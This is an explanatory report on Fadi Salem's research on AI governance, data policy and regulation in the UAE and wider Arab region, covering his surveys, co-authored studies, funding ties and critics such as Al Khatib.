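# Fadi Salem on AI governance, regulation and ethics in the Arab region

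## Who is Fadi Salem, and where do his views come from?

Fadi Salem is a Syrian researcher who studies how governments, especially Arab ones, adopt and regulate digital technology. He directs policy research at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (the School), a public-policy school and research institution in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). His main subject today is AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. The School is close to one of the Arab governments he writes about, and he advises some of the officials whose programmes he analyses.

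Salem trained as a computer engineer at the University of Aleppo and took a master's degree at the London School of Economics. Before joining the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, he worked in the Executive Office of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, advising senior leaders on technology policy and the digital economy, according to the School's staff biography, *Dr. Fadi Salem*. He also edited two technology periodicals and held research posts at the Harvard Kennedy School and the National University of Singapore. He later studied at Oxford, where he matriculated in 2014 and earned a DPhil in public policy from the Blavatnik School of Government, according to *Fadi Salem*, St Antony's College's profile of him as a former student.

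Salem leads the School's centre for research on the future of government and is the founding editor-in-chief of its policy journal, *The Policy Review* (formerly the *Dubai Policy Review*). Outside the School, he co-chairs a UNESCO alliance of public-administration schools on AI and co-directs the Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness Initiative. He is also certified as an AI ethics assessor by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

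He is also one of 24 members of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration (CEPA), which advises the UN on how governments work. The Secretary-General nominated him (United Nations, *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration*, 2025), and the UN's Economic and Social Council approved the list of nominees on 30 July 2025 (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Appointment of 24 experts to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration*). His term runs from 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2029. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Salem does not represent Syria, the country the UN lists him under, or the UAE, where he works.

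### From public data to AI

Salem's reports of the 2010s dealt with what governments can do, and should be allowed to do, with the data people leave behind online. In February 2016 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government published his *A smart city for public value* (2016), a study of Smart Dubai, the emirate's programme to run the city with digital services and data analysis. The programme was then almost three years old, and its stated aims were a better quality of life and greater public "happiness". Salem examined the organisational, technological, cultural and policy problems that stood in the way during its first phase. In *Building a Smart City*, a chapter on the same case, Salem (2017) called such projects "a major socio-technical transformation". On this view, a city that wants to govern through data has to change its administration as well as buy technology. The 2016 study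 presents residents mostly as the people whose happiness the city hopes to raise.

A year later, he surveyed about 19,000 internet users online, across all 22 Arab countries, asking what they thought of governments using their data. In *The Arab Social Media Report 2017*, Salem (2017) used the answers to test the fashionable idea that ministries could gauge public opinion from social media and base policy on it. He concluded that social media data could help but were much less reliable than they looked.

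An analyst who treats each account as a person will miscount the population, because 46% of respondents held more than one account on the same platform and may express different views on each. About 15% admitted giving false personal details, most often a false name. Tracking opinion over time is even harder, because 44% had closed or abandoned at least one account during 2016, so the same accounts don't represent a stable set of people from year to year. Salem warned that respondents were reporting on their own honesty, and he thought that most of those who declined to answer the question about false details had probably given them.

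Some 58% used social media to comment on government policies or services, but when they disliked a policy, only 29% stated their opinion openly. Another 24% censored themselves, and others turned to sarcasm or hints. A ministry that mines posts for complaints will therefore miss many of them, especially where people are most careful. In Gulf News' *Should social media data influence policy making in the region*, Salem said people are often untruthful on social media "because of the culture and available regulations in their country".

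He proposed transparency, more user control and data laws with a clear code of conduct. He thought people should know who uses their information and be able to remove it. He pointed to the UAE's data law, which he said requires government bodies to open their data to the public while protecting privacy. The survey also gave him grounds for optimism, since 69% of respondents said they would support government use of their social media data if it led to better policies, though about half of them had concerns. That figure calls for some caution because the question assumed better policies, and a person can favour data use that improves schools while doubting that a particular government would use the data that way.

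In remarks that appear in The National's *UAE study*, a news report on the survey, Salem placed government practice on a range from "benign and positive uses, to manipulative and aggressive ones". At the benign end he put governments that analyse trends to match policy to public needs, and at the other, governments that store masses of personal data to profile users and study their behaviour.

AI already featured in this work, mostly as the technology that made large-scale data analysis possible. It became more central in a second report from the same year, *The Arab World Online 2017* (Salem, 2017). There Salem described the "datafication" of Arab societies, the process by which more and more of daily life leaves a digital record, and saw AI already in use on an industrial scale in business and government. He also argued that earlier waves of digital enthusiasm had left policymakers "scrambling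 to formulate policies" after the harm or the inequality had appeared, a point he returns to in his later work on AI regulation. More than two decades after the internet's arrival, he noted, the region was still struggling with digital divides between generations and between men and women.

Salem's work on AI follows closely from his earlier work on data. In the 2017 survey, people answered questions about eleven things governments might do with social media data, including profiling, location tracking, sentiment analysis, predicting behaviour and using bots to sway opinion. His slides in *Cybersecurity threats in the Arab region*, a presentation hosted by the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), list the same eleven practices under the heading "AI/Big Data-Driven Government Practices", along with two newer concerns, algorithmic bias and automation bias (trusting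 a machine's output too readily).

Later research by others partly supports his findings on public attitudes. *Social Media Use, Trust and Surveillance in the Arab Region* (2025) uses the 2024/2025 Arab Opinion Index, a survey covering 14 Arab countries. It reports that people rely heavily on social media for information and worry increasingly about misinformation and censorship, though many still discuss politics there. It also finds wide support for regulating content, despite the concern about censorship.

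### Why the Arab region is not one case

Salem usually writes about "the Arab region" or the Middle East and North Africa (MENA), and both labels cover very different countries. In his 2017 data, more than 90% of people were online in three countries, and fewer than half were online in ten of the 22: Egypt, Syria, Sudan, Yemen, Iraq, Mauritania, Libya, Djibouti, the Comoros and Somalia. Several of these ten were at war at the time. At least half were online in each of the six Gulf monarchies.

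The same divide exists in AI. *Bridging the AI Divide*, a 2025 report on AI companies and regulation by Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, contrasts Gulf states that have national AI strategies and billions to invest with countries that have limited digital infrastructure and weak institutions. It cites a $140 billion AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and a $13 billion plan to make Abu Dhabi's government "AI-powered" by 2027. It also cites a forecast, which may predate those commitments, that the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa together will account for only 2–3% of world AI spending by 2028.

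Salem's 2025 survey defines MENA as ten countries: the six Gulf states, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia. All but Egypt were already in the better-connected group in 2017. Sudan, Yemen, Syria and Libya are absent. The 2017 surveys nominally covered the whole region, but coverage was thin where conditions were worst. In *The Arab World Online* survey, Libya, Somalia, Mauritania and Djibouti together supplied about 2% of respondents, and three quarters of all respondents were men. Salem's findings about "Arab" AI companies or "Arab" internet users therefore mainly describe places with working networks, and it would be a mistake to apply them to a state whose ministries lack reliable electricity.

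### Whose words are these?

Salem's name appears on different kinds of document, not all of which are evidence of his opinions. The clearest evidence is work he wrote alone, such as the two 2017 reports, which both carry a notice that the views are the author's and not necessarily the School's. His remarks to journalists are also his own, although reporters choose which ones to print.

Attributing views to Salem takes more care with joint reports. The first author of *Bridging the AI Divide* is Salma Alkhoudi, a research fellow at the School who is also affiliated with Stanford University, followed by Sarah Shaer, also a research fellow at the School, and then Salem. Salem directs the department that produced the report and put his name to it, so he shares responsibility for its conclusions. But readers can't tell from the report which of the three drafted a given sentence, so it is fairest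 to attribute its views to all of them.

A jointly written paper is weaker evidence of each author's views when the group is looser. Salem co-wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with Blomquist, Siegel and thirteen others from universities and policy organisations in several countries. They state that, given their number, "authorship does not imply agreement with every point". Readers can infer that Salem thought the paper worth supporting, but not much more. Panels he moderates are even weaker evidence, because a moderator's job is to draw out other people's views.

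Press articles can combine statements from several sources. Al Bayan's *«محمد بن راشد للإدارة الحكومية» تطلق برامج بحثية وتدريبية بشراكات دولية* (2026), an Arabic news report of 25 November 2026, begins with the School's announcement that it will offer free training aimed at 25 million Arab government employees. Remarks by the School's chief executive, Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, come next, followed by a statement from Salem as head of the centre for research on the future of government. Salem's statement covers the centre's research record, a project to monitor AI safety worldwide, and partnerships with companies and international bodies.

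### Funding and institutional ties

The School opened in 2005 under the patronage of Sheikh Mohammed, the UAE's vice president and prime minister, and in cooperation with the Harvard Kennedy School. Salem once worked in the sheikh's office and has since sat on the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Advisory Board of the Dubai Digital Authority. His speaker page for the 2023 World Governments Summit, *Fadi Salem*, already lists an AI advisory seat at the authority. So when he discusses AI ethics in Dubai, he has an official role in the field.

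Technology companies are also involved in his research. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded *Bridging the AI Divide* with a grant from its Digital Futures Fund. Salem told Al Bayan that Google, Microsoft and Meta were partners in research programmes on AI adoption, digital transformation and online safety, which had by then covered ten Arab countries. All three companies have a commercial interest in how Arab governments regulate AI.

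The 2025 report discloses its grant in its opening pages, where Alkhoudi and colleagues describe themselves as "independent researchers" at the School's policy research department and say that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the School or of Google.org. This is useful because it tells readers who paid for the report and who is responsible for its conclusions, but it is the researchers' own declaration. Readers would learn more from knowing who chose the research questions, whether the funder saw drafts, and whether it could have stopped publication.

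None of these ties shows that a finding is wrong. Whoever paid for a survey, readers can check its percentages by looking at the sample, the wording of the questions and, ideally, someone else's data. But knowing about the ties can help readers decide where to look harder. Sponsors influence which questions researchers ask more easily than they influence the answers, and a researcher who depends on a government's goodwill may describe its failures in general terms. The ties also bring access. Alkhoudi and colleagues thank officials from Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Oman and Qatar, and an outsider probably couldn't have reached many of them.

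Salem's 2017 work fits this mixed picture. His School, which is under a ruler's patronage, published evidence that Arabs censor themselves when they criticise their governments, and he partly blamed regulation. That result was inconvenient for every government in the region, which counts in favour of his independence. But he did not name the governments he had in mind when he spoke of manipulative uses of data, though a survey of 22 countries may not have supported accusations against particular ones. In the Gulf News interview, by contrast, he praised the UAE by name as a country trying "aggressively and proactively" to base policy on data.

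The School's "AI Atlas" may provide a more direct test. The School presented a prototype in November 2026. The atlas maps how government bodies and companies use AI, with a dashboard for decision-makers and an assessment of the ethics and effects of those uses. A Dubai government research programme supports the project, and several public and private bodies in Dubai are collaborating on it. The atlas could therefore include systems used by some of the organisations that help build it. If the School opens the assessments to outsiders, they could check whether any of those organisations is rated poorly.

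## How does he judge the UAE's fast, state-led adoption of AI?

Salem's published judgement of AI in the UAE is mostly favourable, and most of it appears in studies he co-wrote. He and his co-authors credit the government with making AI easy to build and use there, but criticise unclear rules and a shortage of people who can apply ethical standards. They write far less about the police and security services, which at least one critic puts at the centre of the country's AI policy.

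### How the UAE model works

In October 2017 the UAE launched a national AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama minister of state for AI, the first such post in the world. His portfolio expanded in 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work.

The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, the UAE Government's fuller plan that followed, gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind the model. Al Olama writes in the foreword that "the UAE will build an AI economy, not wait for one." The government hopes for up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth, a figure based on the assumption that every industry automates as far as current technology allows.

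Under the strategy, ministries adopt AI early, and companies run pilots with the state as partner or customer. Officials then use lessons from the pilots to write guidelines. Under the last of the strategy's eight objectives, on governance and regulation, the country's AI and Blockchain Council is to review national approaches to data management, ethics and cybersecurity. The same council oversees the strategy as a whole. This order lets officials write rules for systems they have seen working, but people can be subject to a system before anyone has settled the rules for it.

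Dubai took a similar approach. In January 2019, Smart Dubai, the office behind the programme Salem had studied three years earlier, launched ethics guidelines and a self-assessment tool (Smart Dubai, 2019). Its director general, Aisha bin Bishr, said the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules" and that restrictions could stifle innovation. Organisations that build or run an AI system answer the tool's questions about it and score themselves. *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023), written from inside Dubai's digital authority, describes compliance under this arrangement as "decentralized".

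Smart Dubai (2020) reports that Dubai bodies had used the tool on 18 projects after a year. Fifteen belonged to the Roads and Transport Authority, which had made the toolkit mandatory for its AI systems and said it exposed ethical gaps staff had missed. So the tool can help an organisation that wants to use it. But Song counts hundreds of AI uses in Dubai's public and private sectors before 2019, which suggests that most were never assessed with it.

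Smart Dubai also set up an ethics advisory board to discuss how to apply AI ethics and to give strategic advice. Salem was one of its first members. The others listed by Smart Dubai (2019) included officials from Dubai Police and the electricity and water authority, an OECD expert, and staff of IBM, Microsoft and Google, and none of them came from a civil-society group.

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed said that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In April 2026 the federal government announced a plan to use agentic AI in half of government sectors and operations within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. Agentic AI is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

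The Cabinet AI adviser followed in September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and draft laws, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations based on approved sources, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

### Which of these rules bind anyone?

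Few of the UAE's AI policies are legally binding. The strategy is a plan, and Dubai's 2019 guidelines are voluntary except where a body such as the transport authority imposes them on itself. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in June 2024, sets out twelve principles covering matters such as human oversight, safety, privacy and transparency. A commentator quoted in Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, calls it "non-binding". Its principles include compliance with existing law, so any legal force it has comes from other legislation.

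Dubai's AI policy for government bodies, launched in April 2025, comes closer to an obligation because it sets one framework for every department in the emirate. Its principles include explainability, which means that people can understand how a system reached its result. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), which announced the policy, mentions no penalties and no body to check compliance. Government purchasing may have more effect. According to the Dubai Media Office, Dubai's finance department has urged government bodies to buy AI services only from AI companies certified with the Dubai AI Seal. This gives companies a commercial reason to seek certification, but it doesn't cover systems that departments build themselves.

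The UAE's firmest rules cover data and particular uses of AI. The country has had an enforceable data-protection law since 2021, and the law firm Ashurst, in *UAE*, lists changes to data-protection rules as almost the only regulatory controls specific to AI. In September 2026 the Cabinet also approved a resolution on inspecting, registering and licensing autonomous vehicles.

In June 2026 the government also created an overseer for federal bodies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with Al Olama as chairman. It sets standards for AI and data and ensures that federal bodies comply, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. But it also leads the national AI strategy, runs AI-powered data platforms and works to raise the digital economy's share of GDP. The same organisation therefore promotes AI, operates some of it and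 oversees its use, and it reports to the Cabinet that set the adoption target.

The Cabinet AI adviser only makes recommendations, but at the same meeting the Cabinet approved a separate system in which AI helps to issue Cabinet decisions. The announcement does not explain what a human must check before a decision goes out. Confidentiality is one of the adviser's core principles, so outsiders probably won't be able to compare its advice with what ministers decide.

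### The 2023 Dubai study

Salem's most direct comment on AI in Dubai is in *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Impact in Dubai*, which he co-wrote and his School published in March 2023. Dubai's digital authority was a partner in the work, Microsoft supported it, and both had seats on the ethics board.

The researchers sent three surveys to hundreds of government bodies and digital-economy companies in Dubai, according to the Dubai Media Office (2023). The number that answered may be much lower. The data run from 2021 to 2023 and cover digital transformation, data collection and use, AI, blockchain and remote work. One survey dealt with what generative AI could do for government.

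In his summary, Salem said the data suggested "healthy levels of awareness and overall strong positive views" about AI's potential for Dubai's digital economy. He then listed worries about ethical use, the quality and availability of data, legal questions, a lack of AI skills and the limits of Arabic-language tools. Some of these worries were about ChatGPT and similar systems, which were only months old. After the public launch, the School held a closed meeting with Dubai government bodies about what such systems meant for them.

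The report is now a historical record. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, released its Arabic language model Jais five months after the report came out, and the systems officials were asking about in 2023 were far weaker than today's. The study also reflects the views of organisations that use or sell AI, and their optimism about the digital economy doesn't show whether residents were content to have AI used on them.

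### What small AI companies report

*The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*, by Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, provided more detailed evidence in April 2025. It analysed the 81 UAE firms in their ten-country survey of 327 firms, and added interviews and workshops. The UAE firms are small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Sharjah, mostly with tens of employees. Google.org paid for this report too.

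Nearly all of the firms (99%) were using or exploring generative AI, though 23% had got no further than basic trials. Their answers about regulation were more mixed:

| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Rules make AI more secure and trustworthy | nearly 33% |
| Rules improve access to markets | about 29% |
| Rules raise operating costs | about 23% |
| Rules slow innovation | about 23% |
| Rules limit the kinds of AI they can build | about 15% |
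| Lack of in-house ethics expertise limits compliance | over 75% |
| Tight budgets limit compliance | about 72% |
| Regulatory uncertainty limits compliance | nearly 70% |
| Want clear and supportive AI rules from government | nearly 25% |

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing which rules apply now or will apply soon. The three researchers explain that most existing law in the UAE covers data, while the AI ethics guidelines are voluntary, so a firm can't easily tell which guideline will become law or how strictly officials will apply it. One startup told them that working through ambiguous requirements had taken time away from development. Smart Dubai held back from fixed rules in 2019 partly to protect innovation, but vague rules can also slow a small company down, which weakens its case.

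The skills shortage may be harder to fix. Firms lacked people trained in AI ethics, safety and compliance. Clearer laws would not help a company of 20 much if none of its staff knew how to test a model for bias. About three quarters of firms said they were at least somewhat concerned about bias and fairness.

These figures are rough. Even a random sample of 81 firms would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and Alkhoudi and colleagues do not describe their sample as random. They write in their executive summary that most firms find the rules support trust and market access, but in the survey chapter they report that a third or fewer chose each benefit.

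Salem and his two co-authors praise the government's approach. They describe the minister's appointment as a high-level commitment to governance, treat the post and the strategy as a "governance innovation" that other countries study, and call the country's regulation "light-touch but progressive". Because the praise is joint, it does not establish Salem's own view of the post or the strategy.

Their main proposal for oversight is an independent national ethics council of academics, companies and civil society. It would be broader than Dubai's 2019 board and could help align local and federal rules. But like that board, it would only advise, and they want it to speed up AI adoption as well as build trust. A council with both aims might find it awkward to recommend that a ministry drop a popular system.

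### What could the AI Atlas add?

The School's AI Atlas assesses the ethics and effects of each use, which could make up for some of the weaknesses of self-assessment. Decision-makers can sort projects by organisation, sector and stage of implementation, according to Al Bayan. Stanford University researchers are taking part, and the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, runs the research programme that supports the atlas.

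Dubai already has a partial catalogue of AI uses. The foundation and the emirate's digital authority examined more than 100 in their 2025 *Dubai State of AI Report*, but they chose "high-impact, high-return" cases, so the report is closer to a showcase. An atlas that also recorded failed and abandoned projects would be more useful, because a senior official could see that a system never delivered what its supplier had promised, or that several departments had bought tools with the same flaw.

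It is unclear whether the public will be able to see the atlas. Al Bayan describes a dashboard for decision-makers and does not mention public access. Without public access, officials could use the atlas to supervise one another, but a resident who was refused a permit by an automated system could not look up that system. When the government wrote its 2031 strategy, it had released only 537 open datasets, compared with more than 10,000 in Canada. If the atlas leaves out police systems, it will miss the uses that most affect people's liberty.

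### Al Khatib's objection: AI policy as a security regime

Islam Al Khatib takes a much darker view of the same policies in *Beyond Techwashing* (2024), an essay in a collection from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. Al Khatib argues that the UAE's AI policy works as a "security regime", in which economic development and state control reinforce each other.

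G42 is involved in AI projects across most sectors, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. Al Khatib calls this overlap "not incidental", arguing that the state wants AI for surveillance and geopolitical influence as well as growth. The essay links G42 to ToTok, a messaging app suspected of being a spying tool, and cites the UAE's purchase of the Israeli spyware Pegasus.

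Al Khatib then describes the obstacles facing people who might object. The UAE restricts trade unions, and many migrant workers have debts and insecure residency, which makes it risky to complain. The penal code bans people from passing government information to outside organisations without a licence. Al Khatib also considers the country's openness partly marketing. The UAE promotes its Falcon models as open, but the licence for Falcon 180B restricts companies from selling access to it as a hosted service.

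The evidence varies in strength. G42's chairmanship is a matter of record and shows how close the security leadership is to the industry, but not that security aims shaped any particular AI project. ToTok and Pegasus are evidence about surveillance in general more than about AI. On labour, Al Khatib relies mostly on abuses reported at the Expo 2020 site and admits that conditions in the AI sector are difficult to establish. There are also errors, such as crediting the strategy's foreword to Sheikh Mohammed instead of Al Olama, but they do little to weaken the argument.

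Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem discuss some of the same topics but interpret them differently. They describe Sheikh Tahnoon's March 2025 visit to Washington and the resulting AI partnerships, and see the UAE as a "strategically autonomous intermediary" between global technology leaders and the developing world. They present Falcon and Jais as contributions to open AI but do not discuss Falcon's licence terms.

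The difference is sharper on surveillance. They list "predictive policing and AI-assisted surveillance for security" among Dubai's uses of AI, and conclude that such deployments improve efficiency and citizen satisfaction. They add that officials review AI in sensitive areas such as policing against national guidelines, but give no example of a review or its result. They note that internet calling and virtual private networks are costly or restricted in the UAE, but treat this as an expense for startups and do not discuss people's use of these tools to speak privately.

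The report does not mention spyware, trade unions or the limits on speech. A study of small companies can reasonably leave out labour law, but the limits on speech are harder to set aside because they affect how far anyone can trust the survey. Salem's 2017 survey found that most respondents did not openly criticise policies they disliked. Alkhoudi and colleagues kept the firms anonymous, which helps, but a foreign founder who depends on the state for residency, a licence and perhaps a main customer may still be careful when a government-backed school asks about regulation. The complaints in the survey are therefore more likely to be understated than exaggerated.

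## What do Arab AI companies say about regulation, and what follows for regional coordination?

*Bridging the AI Divide* draws on a survey of 327 firms in ten countries, including the UAE companies discussed above, and on interviews with dozens of people in the field, including founders and investors. Alkhoudi, Salem and a third researcher argue that good regulation can make Arab AI companies more competitive and that Arab governments should make their rules more compatible.

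Alkhoudi presented early results in December 2024 at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Saudi Arabia, on a panel that Salem moderated. The transcript, in Digital Watch's *WS #100 Integrating the Global South in Global AI Governance* (2024), helps separate his remarks from hers and shows that the firms' answers are now about two years old.

### The costs and benefits of rules

The researchers asked firms to mark every way regulation had affected their AI work. Among the drawbacks, 22.6% chose higher operating costs, 21.2% chose slower innovation, and just over 15% said rules barred some of their ideas. Among the benefits, 29.1% chose more secure and trustworthy AI, 28.1% chose better access to markets, and 21.9% chose fairer AI.

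The published percentages may not show that more firms gain trust than lose money, because they look like shares of all the boxes ticked rather than shares of firms. In her preview Alkhoudi gave a fourth benefit, greater consumer confidence, at around 17%, which brings the total for the four benefits to about 96%. When respondents can tick several boxes, shares of firms usually add up to well over 100%, whereas shares of ticks add up to exactly 100%. If the figures are shares of ticks, comparing 29.1% of the benefits ticked with 22.6% of the drawbacks ticked doesn't show which one more firms chose, because firms may have ticked more boxes on one question than on the other.

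The same problem affects the figures on what firms want from government. Each firm could choose up to three actions. Research funding received 25.5%, education and training 24.4%, clear and supportive AI rules 22.3%, and tax breaks and other financial incentives 17.9%. These add up to about 90%, so they appear to be shares of all choices; shares of firms would total closer to 300%. If all 327 firms made three choices, about 219 of the 981 choices were for clear and supportive rules. That would be 67% of firms, three times the share that Alkhoudi and colleagues report. The true figure is lower if many firms chose fewer than three actions. Either way, research funding and education and training ranked above clearer rules.

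### Too many rules, or too little certainty?

In her presentation, Alkhoudi said the region "isn't suffering from over-regulation, it's suffering from regulatory uncertainty". Salem took up the point, telling the panel that uncertainty leads many companies and individuals to hold back.

The survey gives this reading some support. Most firms placed their regulatory environment near the middle of a scale from very restrictive to very supportive, and about 63% said uncertainty limited their efforts to comply with ethical standards. But only 8% called uncertainty highly limiting, compared with 16% for their budgets. A firm that rarely deals with regulators could also choose the middle of the scale. The interviews are better evidence, because founders repeatedly told the researchers they were trying to work within rules that were still taking shape.

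Martin Roeske, who handles government affairs for Google in the region, agreed that uncertainty discourages companies. But he defended governments that wait to see how people use AI before they pass laws. Google, whose philanthropic arm funded the research, has an interest in light regulation. Waiting also prolongs the uncertainty he acknowledged. A government could reduce it without an AI law by announcing which voluntary guidelines it intends to make binding, and when.

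A survey of companies is also a poor way to detect too little regulation, because the people harmed by a bad system are often outside the company. Salem seemed aware of this when he asked another panellist whether heavy use of AI, combined with a "lack of ethical standards or regulations", could end up "creating some victims in society". He was moderating, so the question shows concern more than a settled view.

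### Does good governance make firms more competitive?

Alkhoudi and colleagues say regulation helps AI companies, for two main reasons. Customers are more willing to buy an AI service if they trust the rules that protect them, and investors are more willing to fund a company if they can predict what the law will allow. They also cite an OECD finding that countries with clear rules tend to see more AI adoption and innovation. Wealth could explain part of that pattern, since rich countries can often afford both capable regulators and advanced technology.

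Their definition of good governance makes it harder to test the claim that better rules improve competitiveness. In describing the study's aims, they write that "good governance is one that enables good competition and innovation". On that definition, a rule that protected people but slowed companies down would not count as good governance, so good governance could never conflict with competition or innovation. The firms' answers show that they see both benefits and drawbacks in regulation. To show that better rules improve competitiveness, researchers would need to follow sales or investment before and after a country changed its rules.

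### What firms do with data

Firms seem to know their countries' AI policies much better than their data rules. About 10% of firms (31) said they were very familiar with the data rules, compared with about 41% (133) for the AI policies. Alkhoudi and colleagues suggest this is because governments publicise their AI strategies more. Roeske offered another explanation, that every country in the region had some form of privacy law but the detailed regulations on how companies should apply it were still missing.

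Privacy rules worry 77% of firms, and 26% are extremely concerned. Even so, about 35% say they have fully implemented data governance, meaning controls on the quality, origin and privacy of the data their AI uses. At least 83 of these roughly 114 firms did not claim to know the data rules very well. A company can handle data carefully without knowing the law in detail, but it will find it hard to judge whether it complies.

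Access to data is a separate problem. Salem told the panel that open data, which governments publish for anyone to reuse, is "not yet mature around the region", and that this limits the data available for AI development. Another speaker, almost certainly Roeske, said officials who drafted data-protection laws tended to treat everything as sensitive, even data they could easily make anonymous. The transcript attributes this answer to Salem, but the speaker is describing Google's work.

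More than 90% of firms said they had the data systems they needed, which seems to contradict Salem's account of a data shortage. The researchers explain that many of the firms are young companies that rent cloud services, and that common uses such as chatbots and marketing need little data. A company that wanted to train a medical model on local patients would probably be more affected by the shortage.

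### Internal policies and outside checks

Firms are quicker to adopt their own policies than to let outsiders examine their systems:

| Measure | Fully in place | Partly in place | Nothing in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | about 35% | about 42% | under 5% |
| Transparency | about 33% | about 42% | about 5% |
| Risk assessment | about 30% | about 43% | 5–6% |
| Regular compliance audits | 25–30% | about 42% | 7–8% |
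| Third-party evaluation | about 25% | about 42% | about 12% |

Alkhoudi and colleagues point to cost, and suspect that the region lacks established third-party evaluation companies. It is therefore surprising that a quarter of firms report full third-party evaluation, though some may have counted looser arrangements, such as advice from a consultant. All these figures are self-ratings, so the gap between internal and external checks is more informative than the exact levels.

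The findings on record-keeping contradict each other. Alkhoudi said in 2024 that firms were more likely to have full record-keeping than full third-party evaluation. In the final report, she and her co-authors write that only about 4% keep full records of their AI systems' decisions and data, 14.9% have no such practice, and roughly 85% are in between. Those figures add up to about 104%, so at least one is wrong. The report's chart of results for each ethics measure is worth checking before relying on the 4% figure.

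### Whose experience does the survey capture?

The survey leaves out Sudan, Yemen, Syria and Libya, and 68% of its firms came from the six Gulf states. The UAE alone supplied a quarter of all the firms. Egypt, the most populous Arab country, supplied about 19 and Tunisia about five, too few to draw conclusions about Tunisia. The researchers do not explain how they recruited the firms, and companies that had already closed because of regulation could not answer.

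Salem told the panel that some companies were reluctant to share their problems with his researchers, so the most cautious firms may be missing from his findings.

The researchers also did not survey citizens, so when companies say regulation has made AI more trustworthy, that is a seller's view of what customers trust. The survey is better evidence of what firms experience directly, such as the difficulty of working in several countries at once.

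### The case for coordination

Regulatory interoperability is the degree to which a firm that complies with one country's rules can operate under another's without starting again. Some 31.5% of firms reported problems with it across the region, 58.6% did not, and the rest were unsure. These percentages cover all firms, and Alkhoudi had said in her preview that the "vast majority" of those reporting no problem were too small to have tried to expand abroad. In the final report, however, Alkhoudi and colleagues interpret the 31.5% as meaning that about a third of firms working across borders have problems.

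The problem could therefore be much more common among firms that do expand. For illustration, if four in five of the firms reporting no problem had never tried to expand, leaving them out would raise the share with problems from 31.5% to about 59%. The researchers give differing rules on data transfers and AI certification as examples of possible obstacles.

They also want Arab countries to have more influence abroad. They write that many of these countries are "standard-takers rather than standard-makers" because they follow rules that others wrote without them. Only Egypt and Saudi Arabia had formally adopted the OECD's AI principles, a widely supported set of international standards. Salem made a similar complaint on the panel, calling global discussions of AI governance "more of an elite club".

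Exclusion is only part of the explanation. Experts told Alkhoudi that Arab states can join global forums but are not always taken seriously there, and that often only one Arab country attends. Nibal Idlebi of ESCWA, the UN's regional commission, said some delegates lack the technical knowledge to argue their case. Salem agreed that training senior officials would help, and added that language barriers and a lack of money also keep countries away. The panel's adviser from the IEEE, the engineers' body, said anyone can join the working groups that write its technical standards. He also cited the European Union, which mostly uses AI from elsewhere but influenced technology companies by passing one data-protection law for its whole market. Arab countries would also have more leverage if they acted together.

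Alkhoudi and colleagues propose that countries share infrastructure as well as align their rules. Firms complained most often about unreliable internet and the cost of electricity, and some lacked computing hardware. A shared computing centre could help countries that can't afford their own, though a firm with a poor connection would struggle to use it.

Salem also co-wrote a broader argument for cooperation, a 2025 paper by Blomquist and fifteen others on AI safety as a global public good, which is something everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. They argue that companies and states tend to invest too little in AI safety because they pay the costs while everyone shares the benefits. States that mainly use AI from abroad can suffer from this neglect but have little say in the decisions behind it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a shared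 duty could make leading developers less accountable, and that strict requirements could hold back poorer countries. They suggest that national and regional safety measures could become the basis for global ones, as happened in aviation. This implies that Arab states that do not build the most advanced AI should test and monitor the systems they import while still holding the developers responsible.

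### Why a common language may not be enough

Several of the experts Alkhoudi interviewed doubted that Arab countries could unite around AI. They said a shared location, identity or language was not enough, though others thought it should be. Literacy and health care may matter more than AI in countries emerging from decades of war. Some interviewees complained that countries do not share information openly.

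Rivalry is another obstacle to regional coordination. Roeske said most Gulf countries want to become the next global AI hub. A government with that ambition may prefer to keep its own rules attractive to foreign companies, even if common rules would suit small Arab firms better. Alkhoudi and colleagues warn that AI developers can seek out the country with the most permissive rules.

Some national laws also work against a shared market. Pericàs Riera (2026), in *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many Arab countries combine privacy laws modelled on Europe's with stricter requirements to keep data in the country. Egypt, for example, often requires its data-protection authority to approve transfers of personal data abroad. Pericàs Riera also describes AI policy in many Arab states, especially in the Gulf, as security-oriented. Governments that see data as a security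 matter may be slow to let it cross borders.

The businesswoman Najat Benchiba-Savenius wants to go much further than compatible rules. In Shehadi's *Call for regional AI governing body to tackle boom in Middle East*, a May 2025 article in The National, she calls for one regional regulator with "a legally binding approach to AI ethics". She argues that countries are working in isolation and could lose control of the technology, and that a regional body could protect local culture. A single regulator would also spare firms from learning ten sets of rules.

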